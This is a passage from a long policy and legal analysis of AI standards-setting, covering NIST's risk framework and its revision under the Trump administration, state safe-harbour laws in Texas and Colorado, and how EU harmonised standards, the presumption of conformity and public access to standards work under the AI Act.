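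The consensus rule is harder to separate from corporate influence, because blocking consensus is one of the main ways a company can influence a standard. The rule can also produce general wording even when no company blocks consensus. Civil society experts who want to keep decisions about rights out of standards might well oppose a clause that set a permitted level of discrimination, and companies might oppose it because the limit was too strict. Letting the provider choose the limit would then be the easiest compromise.

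Who took part in SC 42 is a more plausible explanation for its decision to concentrate on managing organisations. Companies that sell AI had more to gain from a certificate for the whole organisation than from rules for each product. The product safety definition of risk already existed, and using it needed no new research. But ISO expects its management standards to share common definitions, so the decision to write a management standard also settled the definition of risk. Records of how the committee made that decision would be more informative than records of the later drafting.

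Consultation with affected people may be a similar case in Europe. The October 2025 draft on quality management lists it among the activities that checks on fundamental rights "can include", and puts the procedures for it in an informative (non-binding) annex. Trade unions and patients' groups have held consultations for decades, so immature methods don't explain why it is optional. A binding procedure would take up providers' time and mostly benefit people who aren't on the committee. But Article 9 doesn't explicitly require consultation either, and the draft doesn't show whether anyone proposed a mandatory requirement that was rejected.

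## What changed at NIST when the government changed

Comparing NIST's guidance under two presidents is closer to an experiment than studying JTC 21, because nobody can rerun that committee with different members to see whether its drafts would change. NIST wrote its main AI guidance under President Biden, and since January 2025 it has answered to President Trump. It still publishes voluntary guidance and takes comments from anyone, so a change in the guidance after 2025 is more likely to come from the government than from the people commenting. But this is only one case, and AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so NIST might have revised some of its documents under any president.

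### How NIST wrote the framework

The US Congress asked for an AI risk framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023. The framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Before writing the final text, NIST staff issued a request for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. When it announced the framework, the agency reported receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

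NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* calls this process "consensus-driven". It was not consensus as a standards committee would use the term, since no commenter could block anything. But the process left a much better public record than JTC 21's. The comments are online, so a reader can look up what a company or campaign group asked for and check whether the next draft included it.

There seems to be no published count of the comments by type of commenter. Such a count would have the same weakness as a committee headcount, because a trade association's forty pages would count the same as a citizen's single paragraph. NIST says that "many small group meetings" also informed the framework, but readers can't compare those meetings with the drafts as they can the comments.

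The framework names seven properties of trustworthy AI. The examples in the table are invented and apply them to software that ranks job applicants.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | High-ranked applicants really do tend to be better at the job |
| Safe | The software doesn't endanger anyone's health or property |
| Secure and resilient | Applicants can't raise their rank by hiding text in a CV |
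| Accountable and transparent | Somebody answers for errors, and employers know how the software works |
| Explainable and interpretable | A recruiter can find out why an applicant ranked low |
| Privacy-enhanced | The software doesn't expose applicants' personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equally qualified people from different groups have similar chances |

Organisations pursue these properties through four functions: "govern" (set up responsibilities), "map" (identify risks in context), "measure" and "manage". The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, as does the European draft on risk management.

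NIST has no voting members and doesn't need consensus, yet its framework has no thresholds either. So a framework can end up without thresholds even without a company-heavy committee or a consensus rule. Companies commented on the drafts and may have argued for flexibility. But Congress had also asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST meant it to work in every sector, so a single error limit would have made little sense.

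The companion profile on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content, followed on 26 July 2024. A public working group of more than 2,500 people contributed to it. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with making weapons, false information, harmful bias and environmental damage, and suggests more than 200 actions. Biden had ordered the profile in an October 2023 executive order. The Trump administration was therefore not the first to tell NIST which AI problems to write about, although Biden told it to write a new document and Trump told it to delete parts of an existing one.

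### The instruction to remove three topics

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends, among other policies, that the Department of Commerce, through NIST, revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated reason is that AI should protect free speech and that AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived by ETO AGORA).

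None of the seven properties is on that list. How much of the framework NIST would remove depends on how broadly it reads the word "references".

| In the 2023 framework | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk | Removed | Removed |
| Controls to manage "inequitable outcomes" | Kept | Perhaps removed |
| Harm to "the environment, and the planet" | Kept | Perhaps removed |
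| Fairness, with harmful bias managed | Kept | Perhaps reworded |

On the narrow reading, a company would still have to ask whether its hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, but it would lose the advice to include people with different backgrounds on the team that asks. On the broad reading, the question could also become less prominent. The generative AI profile gives more attention to misinformation than the framework does, but the plan names only the framework, and it isn't clear whether NIST will treat the profile as part of it.

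More than sixteen months later, NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. In August 2026 its website still carried the 2023 text, with a summary of the White House's instruction and a notice that a revised version was in progress. Deleting three topics from a document of this length would be quick, so the agency is presumably either rewriting much more of it or not treating the revision as urgent.

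Companies can keep using the 2023 text, since the instruction doesn't forbid them to manage these risks. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that those who rely on the framework may have to supplement it to keep covering the three topics. A large company with its own policy staff can do this fairly easily, but a small one that adopted the framework to avoid writing its own policy probably won't.

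### New names and a narrower mission

NIST changed names much faster than it changed the framework. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, announced in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre has since become CAISSI, with the extra "S" for "super".

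| | Old name | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Group of outside organisations | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| NIST's page on the subject | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |
| Main guidance | AI Risk Management Framework | AI Risk Management Framework |

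The new term is confusing in standards work, which depends on people using words in the same way. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but in a NIST document it may now mean an ordinary chatbot. ISO, IEC and the EU still write "artificial intelligence", so anyone comparing an American text with an international one has to match up the terms. Among federal agencies, NASA has put the new term in the title of Friesen's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), while some others still write "AI".

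The centre's mission shows its priorities better than the renaming does, since the renaming neither adds nor removes a safety test. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Under Biden, the Safety Institute's published aims included risks to individual rights, which the current mission doesn't mention.

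Much of the technical work has continued, however. The Safety Institute tested advanced models before release together with its British counterpart. In May 2026, its successor announced similar arrangements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Four of the evaluations in NIST's list of the centre's work concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which fits the new emphasis on foreign competitors. So testing for severe misuse continued under the new government, which mainly moved the centre away from harms such as discrimination and towards national security and trade.

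### The consortium kept its members and changed its scope

In November 2023, NIST set up the Safety Institute's consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines and ways of measuring AI. Its members include state and local governments, non-profits and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk. In a May 2026 notice, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name, revised the research scope and invited new members.

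NIST (2026) explained that existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Because the agency set the new scope first, and not after a wave of new companies had joined, the make-up of the consortium is a poor explanation for the change, though some members may have privately asked for it.

In its instructions for applicants, NIST says it chose some of the focus areas according to "current domestic priorities" and that activities may change. But the new scope includes some safety work, such as the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security, which the agency is restarting.

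The rules for joining look neutral but probably favour organisations with more staff. NIST takes complete applications first come, first served, screens every applicant and sets no final deadline. Each member has to sign a contract, called a cooperative research agreement, and contribute expertise, products, data or models. A company can have its lawyers read the contract that week, but a patients' group may need months to find somebody who can. NIST's 2023 notice also invited applications on an ongoing basis and used the same kind of agreement.

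### Zero drafts and standards for AI agents

NIST has also tried to involve more people before a standards committee starts work. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, staff choose a subject, collect suggestions from anyone, and write a preliminary text. They then offer it to a standards body, whose members develop it in the usual way. The first subjects include documenting AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluating AI systems.

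Large companies gain an advantage by supplying first drafts, and the pilot could offset it. A university researcher with five spare hours could get a test into the first draft without joining a committee or learning its procedures.

That researcher still depends on NIST to accept the suggestion and on the committee to keep it. There seems to be no public breakdown of the contributors, so it's too early to tell whether the pilot has brought in anyone who wouldn't have taken part otherwise. A good test would be to count how many suggestions from academics and campaign groups make it into the published standard.

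The 2026 work on AI agents gives industry a more explicit role. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or changing a company's software. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: "industry-led" standards and American leadership in international bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The summary covers security but doesn't mention discrimination or the people affected by an agent's decisions. American policy has favoured standards from the private sector for decades, so the "industry-led" approach predates Trump.

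NIST staff have drafted a report on attacks against AI agents and ways to limit them. NIST (2026) told subscribers on 9 November that staff had reviewed the literature, done their own research and talked to specialists in attacks on machine learning. Anyone can comment on the draft until 18 December. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST still invites public comment under the new government, though both drafts use the president's vocabulary.

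### When state law rewards companies that follow guidance

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a state can give it legal weight by protecting companies that follow it. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that the European Commission checks a finished standard before citing it, while a state law can refer to whatever version NIST publishes next.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids a short list of deliberate abuses, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a violation that a company can't cure may cost it between $80,000 and $200,000. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another nationally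 or internationally recognised risk framework. The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026, so the Act has very probably not changed.

Suppose a company's own review finds that one of its teams built hiring software to screen out people of a particular religion. The company can argue that its work under the profile protects it from liability. A court would then have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a document of more than 200 suggestions, many of which won't apply to hiring. The company may not need the profile, because the Act also protects companies that discover a violation through testing or feedback from others.

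Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further. It required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI, and users of high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme. The law named as models for the programme NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO/IEC standard that the European Commission rejected for the AI Act. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it otherwise complied with either document or an equivalent one.

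The 2024 text shows how such a clause works, but it is a poor guide to what Colorado requires of companies in December 2026, because legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then considered proposals to replace it.

In both states, the reference to the latest version gives a president some influence over state law. If NIST removes a topic from the document, companies no longer have to address it to keep their defence, even though no state legislator has voted on the change. The effect in Texas is probably small, because the Act covers few abuses and misinformation isn't one of them. Weaker advice on fairness would matter more under a law like Colorado's, which was entirely about discrimination. Companies can limit the effect by choosing ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, and a state can avoid it by naming a dated version, though that would also exclude later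 improvements.

The Action Plan could also reduce the value of these defences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) that the plan threatens to divert federal funding from states with burdensome AI rules. If states respond by repealing their laws, companies will have less liability to defend against and so less reason to follow the framework.

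### Should an elected government decide what counts as a risk?

Technical knowledge doesn't settle which harms belong in a risk framework. An engineer can measure how often a chatbot repeats a false statement about an election, but whether a government agency should encourage companies to suppress such statements is a political question. Voters can remove a president whose answer they dislike, but they can't remove a JTC 21 convenor. The 240 organisations that commented on the framework were self-selected, and there's no reason to think their views matched the public's.

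The administration's argument about free speech also has some merit, because companies that want government contracts may treat even voluntary advice on misinformation as pressure to remove lawful speech. Someone can accept this argument and still think that misinformation does a lot of harm.

The free-speech argument works less well for the other two topics. A note about the electricity used to train a model doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The advice on diverse teams is easier to dispute, but its purpose was partly technical, because people with different backgrounds may notice different failures. NIST could have asked for evidence on whether this works and revised the advice accordingly, but the instruction to "eliminate references" doesn't require such evidence.

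Congress also has democratic authority. It ordered the framework in the 2020 Act and hasn't repealed that part of the law. It left the content largely to an agency inside the executive branch, so the president probably has the power to give the instruction, but the instruction is a weaker mandate than a new law would be.

Another objection is that if each new administration deletes its predecessor's topics, a company that plans five years ahead will trust the framework less, and foreign regulators will have less reason to build on it. But a later government can also restore the deleted topics without waiting for a committee to agree.

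Influence may also have moved from NIST's comment process to the White House. A company that can persuade the White House doesn't need to persuade NIST through comments. Companies sent the administration their views before it wrote the Action Plan. The plan's proposal on state AI laws closely matches what several large companies had requested, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doesn't report that any company asked for the three topics to be removed, and this part of the plan looks more like the president's own politics.

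A president can change NIST's priorities faster than commenters can. The framework took about eighteen months of consultation, but NIST retitled its main AI page a day after the executive order. The framework's text has been slower to change, and perhaps harder. If NIST publishes a draft of the revision, readers can compare the comments on it with the final version to see whether anyone outside the government persuaded the agency to keep a passage. If it publishes only a finished text, readers can still use the online comments from 2021 and 2022 to see who asked for the passages it deleted.

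## What a presumption of conformity covers when a standard leaves something out

If NIST deletes a topic from its framework, companies lose some advice. A gap in a European standard can matter more because authorities presume that a product meeting a cited standard also meets the law. The extent of that presumption depends mostly on Article 40 of the AI Act, which grants it to high-risk systems that conform to cited standards only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

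A provider can't use a standard on logging to show that its training data are good enough. A provider can follow only part of a standard, but then gets the presumption only for the requirements that part covers.

### What counts as covered

A standard's Annex Z shows which legal requirements its clauses cover. Suppose it lists a clause beside Article 12(1), which requires automatic logs, but nothing beside Article 12(2), which covers the events those logs must capture. A provider that meets the clause is presumed to comply with the requirement to have automatic logs, but it must still show by other means that the logs capture the required events.

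The annex may not settle the matter, though. The committee writes it, the Commission checks it, and Article 40 doesn't mention it. A committee could list a clause beside the Act's rules on bias even if the clause deals with only one kind of bias. The phrase "to the extent that" suggests the presumption covers only what the clause deals with. But a provider that relied on a table the Commission had accepted could reasonably argue that the presumption covers the whole rule.

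The Act also leaves unclear whether the presumption applies to EN 18286 on quality management, the only main standard cited so far. For high-risk systems, the first paragraph of Article 40 gives the presumption for requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but quality management is in Section 3. In July 2026 lawmakers amended the next paragraph, which now mentions a presumption for both sections, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They didn't change the first paragraph, so the text doesn't quite extend the presumption to quality management, though lawmakers evidently intended it to and a court would probably agree.

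The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which excludes part of it from the presumption. For example, it might cite a standard on bias but exclude a clause that lets providers choose which groups to test. A provider could still use that clause, but would have to prove that its choice of groups meets the Act's requirements. The rest of the standard would still carry the presumption, so a restriction is a useful compromise when companies are waiting for a standard that has one bad clause.

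### The James Elliott case

The leading judgment on the presumption concerns a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction laid the centre's floors on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained the mineral pyrite, cracks made the building unusable, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. The builder sued under Irish sales law, which requires goods to be fit for their purpose.

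A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and its annex stated that compliance with the listed clauses "confers a presumption of fitness" for the intended uses. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether Irish judges had to apply that presumption to the contract.

The CJEU (2016) ruled that the presumption of conformity exists only so that products can circulate freely in the EU, and that it doesn't decide whether a seller has kept a contract. A national judge in such a dispute can also accept tests other than the ones in the standard. But the court held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", even though a private organisation develops it, so EU judges can rule on what it means.

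Under the judgment, member states also can't demand more from products that meet a standard before allowing them on the market, even if they think the standard is weak. Germany had lost a case over this in 2014. Both cases were about construction products, but the AI Act follows the same model. A country that finds a European standard on bias too weak therefore probably can't make every hiring tool pass an extra test before sale. It would have to use the Act's own procedures or rely on its laws about employers.

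### Three kinds of gap

A standard can omit a legal requirement, cover it weakly, or lack a protection that the Act never required. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | Example | Does the presumption apply? | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard omits a requirement | A logging standard doesn't deal with which events to record | No | The provider's own evidence is inadequate |
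| The standard covers a requirement weakly | A robustness test uses only five cases | Yes | The system breaks the Act although it passed the test |
| The Act doesn't require the protection | A standard sets no limit on energy use | There is no requirement to presume anything about | The system presents a risk despite complying with the Act |

If the standard omits a requirement, the provider has to explain in its technical documentation how the system meets it, and an authority can object that the explanation isn't good enough. If the standard covers the requirement weakly, the burden of proof moves to the authority, which needs its own evidence, such as test results or records of the system's performance in use. Article 40 doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

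A weak clause can therefore protect a provider better than no clause. An authority with few engineers may well decide not to challenge a system that has passed the official test, even if the test was easy. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would do better to help write a weak clause on bias than to keep bias out of the standard.

A committee hasn't failed to do its job if it leaves out a protection that the Act doesn't require. For example, the Act sets no limit on energy use for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke note that the July 2026 amendment may even have deleted the instruction to request standards work on energy, because lawmakers didn't make clear how much of the old paragraph they were replacing.

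### A hiring tool that passes a test for sex

It isn't always obvious whether a standard omits a requirement or covers it weakly. Suppose that in 2028, when the Act's duties for hiring software apply, the Commission has cited a standard on bias with one numerical test. The tool must select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and the reverse. The annex lists this test beside the Act's rules on bias in Article 10. (The real draft may look quite different.)

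A provider runs its tool on 2,000 applicants, 200 of whom have said that they are disabled.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Women | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Disabled applicants | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All other applicants | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |

Women's selection rate is 90% of men's, so the tool passes. Disabled applicants' rate is half that of everyone else, but the standard doesn't require the provider to calculate it. If disabled applicants had been selected at the same rate as everyone else, 40 would have got through instead of 20. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, which is a good reason to look for a cause. The tool might be lowering people's scores for months away from work during an illness. The two groups might also differ in their qualifications, so the gap doesn't prove discrimination.

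Under Article 43, providers of hiring tools always assess their own products, so no outside body sees these figures before the tool goes on sale. The provider records that it passed the test and declares that the tool conforms to the Act. It may also benefit from a presumption in Article 42 that doesn't depend on a standard. If the provider trained and tested the tool on data that reflect the setting where employers will use it, authorities presume that the data suit that setting. Ten years of local hiring records might qualify, even if local employers rejected disabled people throughout that period.

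Neither presumption removes the provider's separate duty under Article 9 to identify risks to fundamental rights. A provider whose risk file doesn't mention disability could be in breach of that duty, whatever the tool's result on the test for sex. These overlapping duties make a gap in a single standard less harmful, as long as the risk management standard doesn't have the same gap.

The **market surveillance authority** is the national body that checks products already on sale. Under Article 79, it must evaluate an AI system once it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can inspect the provider's documents and training data. It must also inform and cooperate with the bodies that enforce rights, such as an equality body. These bodies can ask it to organise a technical test of the system.

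The provider will argue that the standard covers Article 10's rules on bias, so the authority must presume that the tool meets them unless it can prove otherwise. The authority can reply that the standard doesn't deal with disability, so the presumption doesn't extend to it. The authority has the better argument, because the phrase "to the extent that" would mean little if a committee could extend the presumption just by claiming in its table that the standard covers more than it does. But no court has decided the point, and a careful authority would test the tool itself in case it lost the argument.

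If the authority finds that the tool breaks the Act, the provider has at most 15 working days to correct it or take it off the market. That is little time to retrain and test a model, so some providers would probably withdraw the tool first. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The restriction or ban stands if none of them objects within three months. If any of them does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified.

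Even if the authority accepts that the tool complies with the Act, Article 82 lets it find, after consulting the equality body, that the tool still presents a risk to fundamental rights. It must then require the provider to remove the risk, so the presumption can't fully protect a harmful system. But Article 82 is a weaker remedy, because the Commission reviews every finding with no fixed deadline, and it would be hard to justify fining a provider that had followed the law.

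Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, has had sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. The office also assesses standards before citation, so it would find it harder than a national authority to conclude that a standard it had approved was inadequate.

A disabled applicant who is rejected can complain to the authority, which has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate it individually. The applicant can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. The most direct remedy is to sue the employer under equality law.

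The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids practices that seem neutral but put disabled people at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. The applicant doesn't have to prove intent. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The selection rates in the table could well shift the burden of proof to the employer, whereas under the AI Act the same tool might be presumed to conform.

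The reasoning in James Elliott suggests that the employer couldn't rely on the AI Act's presumption here, because that presumption concerns market access. There seems to be no equality law ruling on this. The employer could still cite the standard as evidence of care, but good intentions don't justify a practice with a discriminatory effect, and testing for sex discrimination provides little evidence about disability discrimination.

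The applicant's main difficulty is getting the figures. An explanation of one decision doesn't show how the tool treated everyone else. Even the employer may not have enough data. If it had 200 applicants, 20 of them disabled, at the same rates the tool would select two disabled applicants instead of four, and chance alone would produce a result that low or lower more than a fifth of the time. The provider is best placed to notice the pattern because it can pool results from many employers, but the standard gives it no reason to look.

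### Correcting the standard

Banning one tool doesn't help applicants to employers that use another tool that passed the same test. To help them, somebody has to change the standard or its legal effect.

The Commission can first catch an omission before it cites the standard. It told the Ombudsman that its checklist requires a standard to have clear wording and reproducible tests, to be coherent with EU law, and not to interpret legal requirements. The invented test, which covers only sex, is clear and reproducible, so assessors would notice the missing groups only if they compared it with the law.

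The 80% limit creates a different problem because it effectively decides how much inequality the Act permits, which looks like interpreting a legal requirement. If the committee deleted the figure and let each provider choose its own, the standard could fail the criterion against leaving room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet both criteria fairly easily when it specifies how strong a ladder must be, but it may have to break one of them when it sets a limit for discrimination.

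After a standard is cited, member states and Parliament can formally object to it, and under the Act a ban on a system can also lead to an objection. An authority that bans a system under Article 79 must state whether shortcomings in a standard caused the problem. If the Commission finds the ban justified and attributes the problem to the standard, Article 81 requires it to start the formal objection procedure. An applicant's complaint could therefore lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the standard, but only after an evaluation, a national ban and a Commission review.

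The Commission can adopt its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", but only if it has not cited a standard covering the same requirement and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The summary above the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the first condition along with the other permitted grounds but omits the second, which makes common specifications look easier to use than they are.

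If the Commission cites the invented standard in full and later regrets it, it probably can't add a common specification on disability without first restricting or withdrawing the citation. It could argue that the standard never covered disability, but then it would have to admit that its original assessment missed the gap. The time to insist on a better test is therefore before citation, though that is also when companies waiting for a standard are likely to press the Commission to accept what it has.

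The committees missed the Commission's deadline for most of the AI Act standards, which is one ground for adopting common specifications. The Commission can still say that it expects to cite the standards within a reasonable period. It told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance could help providers, but it wouldn't give them a presumption of conformity.

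Common specifications would also be stricter than standards in one respect, because a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. But common specifications can only spell out requirements already in the Act, so they can't add a protection that lawmakers left out.

### When a standard replaces an outside assessment

For some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, standards also affect who checks the product before sale. Article 43 lets a provider that has applied harmonised standards choose between assessing itself and paying a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products. The provider must use the notified body if there are no applicable standards or common specifications, or if it has applied only part of a standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs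 the outside assessment for the restricted part.

A weak standard is especially risky here because it can both lower the requirement and remove the outside check. Suppose a standard tests a face recognition system's average accuracy but not its accuracy for people with different skin tones. A provider that applies the standard in full can assess its own system, so nobody outside the company might check its accuracy by skin tone until the system is in use.

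The Act is less clear about what happens when the standards omit a whole requirement. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment if they have "fully applied" the standards, which a provider could do even if the standards were incomplete. For products such as toys, Article 43 lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment only if the standards they apply cover all the requirements in Section 2, but the rule for biometrics doesn't state that condition. An authority could argue that no standard exists for the omitted requirement, so the provider needs a notified body at least for that requirement. This reading is safer for the public, but the text doesn't settle whether it is correct.

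The rule also gives biometrics companies a reason to want standards soon. Other developers may benefit from delay, but if the standards aren't ready when the duties begin in December 2027, biometrics companies will have to pay for outside assessments. They might accept a stricter standard to finish on time, or push for a quick and vague one.

An outside assessment doesn't guarantee safety. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have criticised the system because notified bodies are often private companies under contract to the providers they assess. All four co-authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which monitors assessors, so they may be inclined to value assessment highly. For police, immigration and asylum systems, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other listed uses without a new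 law if self-assessment proves inadequate and there are enough assessors.

### The right to read the standard

People have to read a standard to find what it leaves out, and standards bodies normally charge for copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law and people must have free access to the law.

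Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, calls the decision a landmark. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the decision requires the EU to publish harmonised standards without waiting for a request, but concedes that its reach is "somewhat ambiguous".

A second judgment, of 21 April 2026, went further in that it concerned international standards that no European committee had adopted. EU tobacco law sets limits on the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. According to the case notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the court considered whether companies and authorities can enforce standards that the EU hasn't published, and the requirement of free access to them. Baldari (2026) reported for the news site Eunews that access has to be free,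 effective and unrestricted because anyone with an interest must be able to check cigarettes against the limits.

The Dutch anti-smoking foundation in that case had a complaint similar to the disabled applicants'. It argued that ISO's method measures too little because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that stay open in the machine. The foundation can make that argument because it can read the standard, but that access doesn't oblige anyone to change the method.

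CEN and CENELEC (2026) read the judgment narrowly, welcoming it as confirming the current approach and stressing that the court hadn't ruled on copyright. People may therefore have a right to read a standard but not to republish it. ISO and IEC have brought a separate case against the Commission over access to international standards. According to the case notice, *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they accuse the Commission of failing to consult them and of not assessing whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones. There appears to be no ruling yet. The outcome matters for AI because JTC 21 is adopting several ISO/IEC texts.

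Since the Commission has cited EN 18286, anyone should now be able to read it for free. The Commission argues that the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts, because they have no legal effect, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. This position is legally plausible, but it means the public gains the right to read a standard only after the committee has decided what to leave out.

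### Can lawmakers leave choices about rights to private bodies?

The hiring standard sets which groups to test and how large a gap to accept, and engineering can't settle either choice. Critics argue that EU law doesn't allow lawmakers to leave such choices to private organisations. They rely on *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion. The AI Act puts no figure on accuracy or acceptable risk, so a committee that fills in the details has considerable discretion. Once its standard is cited, authorities must presume that products meeting it are lawful.

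Legal scholars were discussing this well before the AI Act. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*, examined whether the EU may lawfully delegate rule-making to standards bodies while James Elliott was still before the European Court of Justice. After the judgment, van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, expected the court to review the legality of standards more actively. They also reported that the European Parliament had called for more control over standards in July 2017.

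In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission a paper by a lawyer it had hired. The lawyer made a more limited argument, that standards work must follow the rule-of-law principles in the EU's treaty and its charter of rights, especially on transparency and participation. Under this argument, private committees could still write the standards, provided they worked more openly.

The Commission answers that it never gives up control, because it orders the standards, monitors the drafting and assesses the result. The CJEU's judgment in James Elliott supports this defence, describing the standard for crushed stone as a measure "strictly governed by the essential requirements" of the law and "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission".

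That description fits stone better than it fits AI. The Commission's order for the stone standard listed the products and characteristics that the committee had to cover, and a laboratory can measure sulphur. The AI Act's requirements are far more open-ended, so they govern the committee's choices less strictly. The court was also explaining why it could interpret the standard, and the Irish judges hadn't asked it whether the delegation was lawful.

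The Commission weakened its own defence when it told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies with the law. Someone has to decide whether the 80% limit is a technical or a legal question. If it is technical, a private committee has chosen how much inequality is acceptable, and the Commission can't change the figure. If it is legal, the committee shouldn't be answering it.

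The Commission could also point out that standards are voluntary, but the court held in James Elliott that a standard still has legal effects when there are other ways to prove compliance. For biometrics, choosing another way also means paying for an outside assessment.

The delegation argument is strongest against a clause that sets a limit. A committee can define how to calculate a selection rate without deciding how much inequality is lawful, although even then, choosing which groups to compare can be a decision about rights. But stopping committees from setting limits wouldn't necessarily give the decision to anyone elected. The current draft on risk management lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, and that decision is even less public than a committee's. Critics who want democratic control need lawmakers to set the limit, or the Commission to do so through common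 specifications, on which member states vote.

No EU court appears to have decided whether this kind of delegation is lawful. James Elliott established that judges can interpret a harmonised standard, but declaring one invalid would go much further. The question could reach court in a dispute like the one over the hiring tool, where the provider would rely on the standard to challenge a ban. The national judge could then ask the Court of Justice whether the committee had the power to decide that a test for sex bias was enough.

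## Catastrophic risk and the standards for general-purpose models

A company can build hiring software on a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. The standards that the Commission ordered from JTC 21 cover the hiring software but not the model, because they support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III. The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models are in Chapter V. Nannini and colleagues explain that the law treats the model and the product built on it separately, and that a different company may be responsible for each.

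If the hiring company meets every high-risk standard, it will have identified the risks to applicants, kept logs and tested the software's accuracy. It won't have checked whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent, because that isn't what recruiters use the software for. But other people can use the same model through other products. The company's declaration that its software conforms to the Act therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tested the model for weapons assistance or loss of human control.

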